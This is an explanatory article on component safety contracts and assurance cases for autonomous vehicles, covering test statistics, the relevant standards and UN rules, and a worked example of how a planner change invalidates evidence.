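The confidence is 99.9 per cent for perception and the brakes, and 99.8 per cent for the whole car. Eight hours of testing without the manufacturers' guarantees gave only 91.55 per cent, which the tool exceeded within 15 minutes when it used the guarantees.

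The paper presents this as a comparison with testing the whole car, but the simulations behind the 91.55 per cent result check only the perception contract. The assurance case also relies on the controller proof and the assumption about the brakes. The three extra points therefore come from the manufacturers' guarantees rather than from dividing the car into components. A test of the complete car might even have given a higher figure, because the car can often keep its distance despite an error above 0.1 metres.

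A second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, does include a test of the whole system, alongside an approach that relies on guarantees for the sensors and motors. Neither approach found a failure in eight hours. The 1,752 runs of the whole drone gave a minimum probability of passing of 99.61 per cent. The other approach counted 1,980 scenes as passes because the sensors and motors were within their guaranteed conditions, and simulated 1,738 more, which gave a minimum of 99.81 per cent. This halves the maximum failure rate if the guarantees are true, but nobody tested them in the study.

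### Reading the generated case

For each claim, the tool prints the component, its assumptions and guarantees, and the evidence. Test entries include the scenario file, the number of runs and the number of violations. These details let a reviewer check more than the final percentage.

The counts in the braking study, for example, are inconsistent. In the test with the guarantees, perception failed in 197 of 3,643 runs in the uncertain conditions, or 5.4 per cent. If perception never fails in the other third of scenes, the test without the guarantees, which covered all conditions, should have had about 128 failures in 3,594 runs, or 3.6 per cent. It had 220. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the sensor models break their guarantees in conditions where the proof relies on them, or the two tests sampled different mixes of scenes. A reviewer should find out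 which before accepting the 94.59 per cent figure.

The top-level contract's assumptions limit the car's own speed to 5.4 (about 19 km/h if the unit is metres per second) and limit how much that speed may rise in one step. A controller that accelerated too hard would break this assumption and satisfy the contract vacuously. The simulations don't measure how often this happens, because they check only the perception contract, which has no such assumption.

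Finally, the perception entry lists the scenario file but has no separate field for the controller that was driving. If engineers replaced the controller, the old entry would still look current.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed before anyone knows which vehicle will use it. The supplier has to assume safety requirements and a surrounding design, and the vehicle manufacturer has to establish that these assumptions are valid for its vehicle. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues point out in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the standard specifies what information is needed but gives no guidance on how to capture and validate the assumptions. They were writing about the first edition, and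 a second was published in 2018.

A reusable component can have two kinds of contract. A strong contract must hold in every vehicle for which the component is intended, while a weak contract describes how the component behaves in some of them. For a pedestrian detector, a strong contract might require ten images per second from a camera at a stated height. Weak contracts could then give the detector's violation rate at different speeds and distances. A carmaker that buys the detector would use the rates for the speeds and distances that match its own planner. If none matched, it would know which tests to add.

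Many failures of learned components involve no fault. For example, a detector may work exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such failures, along with foreseeable misuse, and directs developers to look for the conditions that trigger them. The specification ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components, including their training data and safety argument.

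UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the case. A case might claim, for example, that at most 0.5 per cent of pedestrians in encounters move faster than the limit in M2. A runtime monitor detects one running pedestrian and triggers a response. The indicator counts such events across the fleet and shows when the claim is wrong, even if no car has hit anyone.

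### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules center on the safety case. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after deployment.

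The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that countries in the 1998 agreement may then write the rules into their own law.

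Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, but an official of the working party behind them told AFP they would do so in January 2027. The official's date is safer for planning. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new UN Regulation as No. 185.

According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Approval will therefore depend heavily on how well assessors question the safety argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June proposal to make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, much as a contract for a simulation model would. Detailed guidance on the rules was still a draft in the spring, with a revision due in September, according to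 GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Assumptions that are missing from the contract

Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, argue that a component cannot be declared safe just because its listed assumptions hold, since nobody can prove that the list is complete. A formal model may oversimplify the world, and developers cannot reliably name everything their software depends on. Graydon and Bate cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which reused software from Ariane 4 but flew with a higher horizontal speed than that software could handle.

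They also point out that a component is dangerous only in a particular system. Their example is software that estimates how much fuel a lorry has left. The software has no mass or energy of its own, but a wrong estimate can let the tank run dry, and some heavy vehicles are hard to control without engine power. A supplier who doesn't know the vehicle can only guess which properties will matter.

Much of the evidence is specific to one system too. If a carmaker compiles the same code for a different processor, it has to run the tests again, although it can keep the test plan. Graydon and Bate therefore suggest splitting the component's argument into a part with evidence that applies everywhere, such as a check that the test plan covers the requirements, and a template in which each carmaker enters its own test results. They also suggest giving every contract a confidence level and a status,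 so that nobody mistakes an early design target for a tested guarantee.

Replacing the planner affects a learned detector much as replacing the processor does. The test plan remains useful, but the violation rate measured before the change may no longer apply.

Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd argue in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) that uncertainty can lie in the evidence, in the stated context, and in the step from evidence to claim. More test runs reduce only part of it. They conclude that developers should combine measurements with qualitative arguments and keep revising the safety case after deployment.

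Contracts are still worth using despite both objections, because a safety case without them has the same hidden assumptions and fewer written ones. Carmakers can respond by repeating the hazard analysis for each vehicle and by searching their records for unexplained failures, in which the car broke its top-level requirement even though every component met its guarantee and every listed assumption held. Such a failure means that the proof is wrong or an assumption is missing. If a fleet records 3,000 encounters without one, the carmaker can be 95 per cent confident that they occur in fewer than about 0.1 per cent of encounters, provided that the monitors would have detected them. The carmaker can include that figure in the safety case as an allowance for the unknown, but it is far too large to support a limit of one severe impact per million encounters.

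### A planner that drives closer to parked cars

*ScenicProver* lists as an advantage of composition that engineers need to retest only the components they have changed. This is true for proofs, which hold for all traces, but test results apply only to the traces that the complete system produced, and a new planner produces different ones.

Suppose a carmaker retrains its planner to make better progress on narrow streets. The old version left 1.2 metres between the car and parked vehicles, and the new one leaves 0.7. No other component changes. The numbers in this example are invented, apart from those carried over from the braking rule.

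A pedestrian is standing 1 metre beyond the end of a parked van, 10 centimetres behind the line of its side. The camera is in the middle of a car 1.8 metres wide, so it used to pass 2.1 metres from that line and now passes 1.6 metres from it. By similar triangles, the pedestrian comes into view at a distance along the road of

The result is 1 × (1 + 2.1/0.1) = 22 metres with the old planner and 1 × (1 + 1.6/0.1) = 17 metres with the new one.

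The camera is 2 metres behind the front bumper, so when the pedestrian appears, the gap in front of the bumper is 20 metres with the old planner and 15 metres with the new one. At 50 km/h, the braking rule for M1 needs a gap of about 16 metres plus the sensing tolerance, so only the old planner leaves enough room.

The proof that M1 to M4 rule out an impact is still correct, but it assumes the car has room to stop when the pedestrian first appears, and the new planner does not meet this condition. To meet it with a sensing tolerance of 1 metre, the car would have to pass the van at no more than about 46 km/h.

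The rest of the evidence divides as follows:

| Evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Proof that a separate filter brakes when "safe" fails | Still valid |
| Tests that a learned planner obeys M1 | Repeat, using the same generated inputs |
| Labelled recordings of pedestrians | Images and labels still valid, violation rate out of date |
| Simulations with the planner in the loop | Repeat, using the old scenes and new ones with narrow gaps |
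| Measured accuracy of simulated camera images | Valid only for the viewpoints that were checked |
| Track tests of the brakes | Still valid if the new planner brakes no harder or more often than in the tests |
| Rain monitor | Still valid |
| Monitors of pedestrians and of the detector | Recalculate thresholds and deadlines |

The carmaker has to recalculate the detector's violation rate for the new mix of encounters. Suppose the detector breaks its contract in 3 per cent of encounters where the car passes within 1 metre of parked vehicles, and in 0.2 per cent of all others. Close passes made up 2 per cent of encounters under the old planner, so the overall rate was 0.26 per cent. If they make up 30 per cent under the new planner, the rate rises to 1.04 per cent, which exceeds a sensing budget of 0.6 per cent.

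Two monitor settings also fail. One monitor raises an alarm when a pedestrian is predicted to come within 1.2 metres of the strip of road the car will cover. With the new planner, a person behind the van is 0.8 metres from that strip instead of 1.3, so the monitor would raise an alarm for everyone who stands there. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 metres would stop the alarms, but the 1.2 metres came from measured prediction errors, which have not shrunk. The team has to measure the errors again with the new planner, then choose a clearance and a speed that suit the results.

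The other monitor compares the camera with the lidar. It takes 0.2 seconds to detect a missed pedestrian, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. At 50 km/h and with braking of 7 m/s², the car needs 19.3 metres to stop. The old planner left 20 metres, so the monitor was just fast enough, but with 15 metres its warning comes too late.

### Rechecking the unchanged components

The steering contract may allow the car to deviate 0.3 metres from its planned path, and the sensing contract may allow an error of 0.3 metres in the position of a parked car. In the worst case, these errors reduce the clearance by 0.6 metres. With the old planner, that still left 0.6 metres between the cars, but with the new one it leaves only 0.1. Neither supplier has broken its contract. Either steering and sensing must both become more accurate, or the planner must leave more room.

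A fully open car door extends about a metre. When the planner left 1.2 metres, the safety case did not need to cover doors, at least when steering and sensing errors were small. At 0.7 metres, the car's safety depends on nobody opening a door at the wrong moment. Graydon and Bate warn about this kind of missing assumption. A search for changed contracts would not find it because no contract mentions doors. The carmaker can find it only by repeating the hazard analysis for the new driving style.

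The assumption about pedestrian speed needs another check. Someone between two parked cars may step back when a car passes close by, or hurry across before it arrives. This part of M2 is closed-loop only, so the carmaker has to observe people near cars running the new planner under supervision.

A carmaker could avoid much of this work by making the driving style part of the planner's contract. If the planner guaranteed at least 1 metre of clearance, or a speed below 30 km/h when it had less, the sensing team could collect evidence for that whole range in advance. Any retrained planner that kept the guarantee would stay within the range. The team would still have to measure how often the planner drove near the limits.

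### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer can ask six questions about each assumption. The answers here are for M3, the limit on the error in a pedestrian's position, in areas beside parked cars.

| Question | A sufficient answer |
|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The sensing team guarantees it. The planning team must notify them before it changes clearances or speeds. |
| What kind of assumption is it? | Open-loop with conditions. |
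| What is the evidence? | The number of encounters and violations for each range of clearance and speed, with confidence limits. |
| Which driving policy was in control? | The planner version, or a human driver, for each recording. Also the mix of encounters measured with the version to be released. |
| What monitors it? | A comparison of camera and lidar, with its delay, its false-alarm rate and the shortest distance at which it is still in time. |
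| What happens when it fails? | The car brakes. If the fleet's violation rate exceeds the budget, all cars slow down beside parked vehicles until the team has corrected the problem. |

The owner should be a team that can act on the answer. Nobody owns pedestrian behaviour, so for M2 the reviewer should ask who measures it and who has authority to lower the car's speed if the limit proves wrong. For a supplier's guarantee, such as the radar accuracy in the braking study, the carmaker should show that its own vehicle meets the supplier's conditions.

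"No violations" does not sufficiently answer the question about evidence unless the answer includes the number of encounters in which the assumption held. The reviewer should also compare the planner version in the fourth answer with the one awaiting release. If they differ, the sensing team should show that it has recalculated the rates or repeated the tests.
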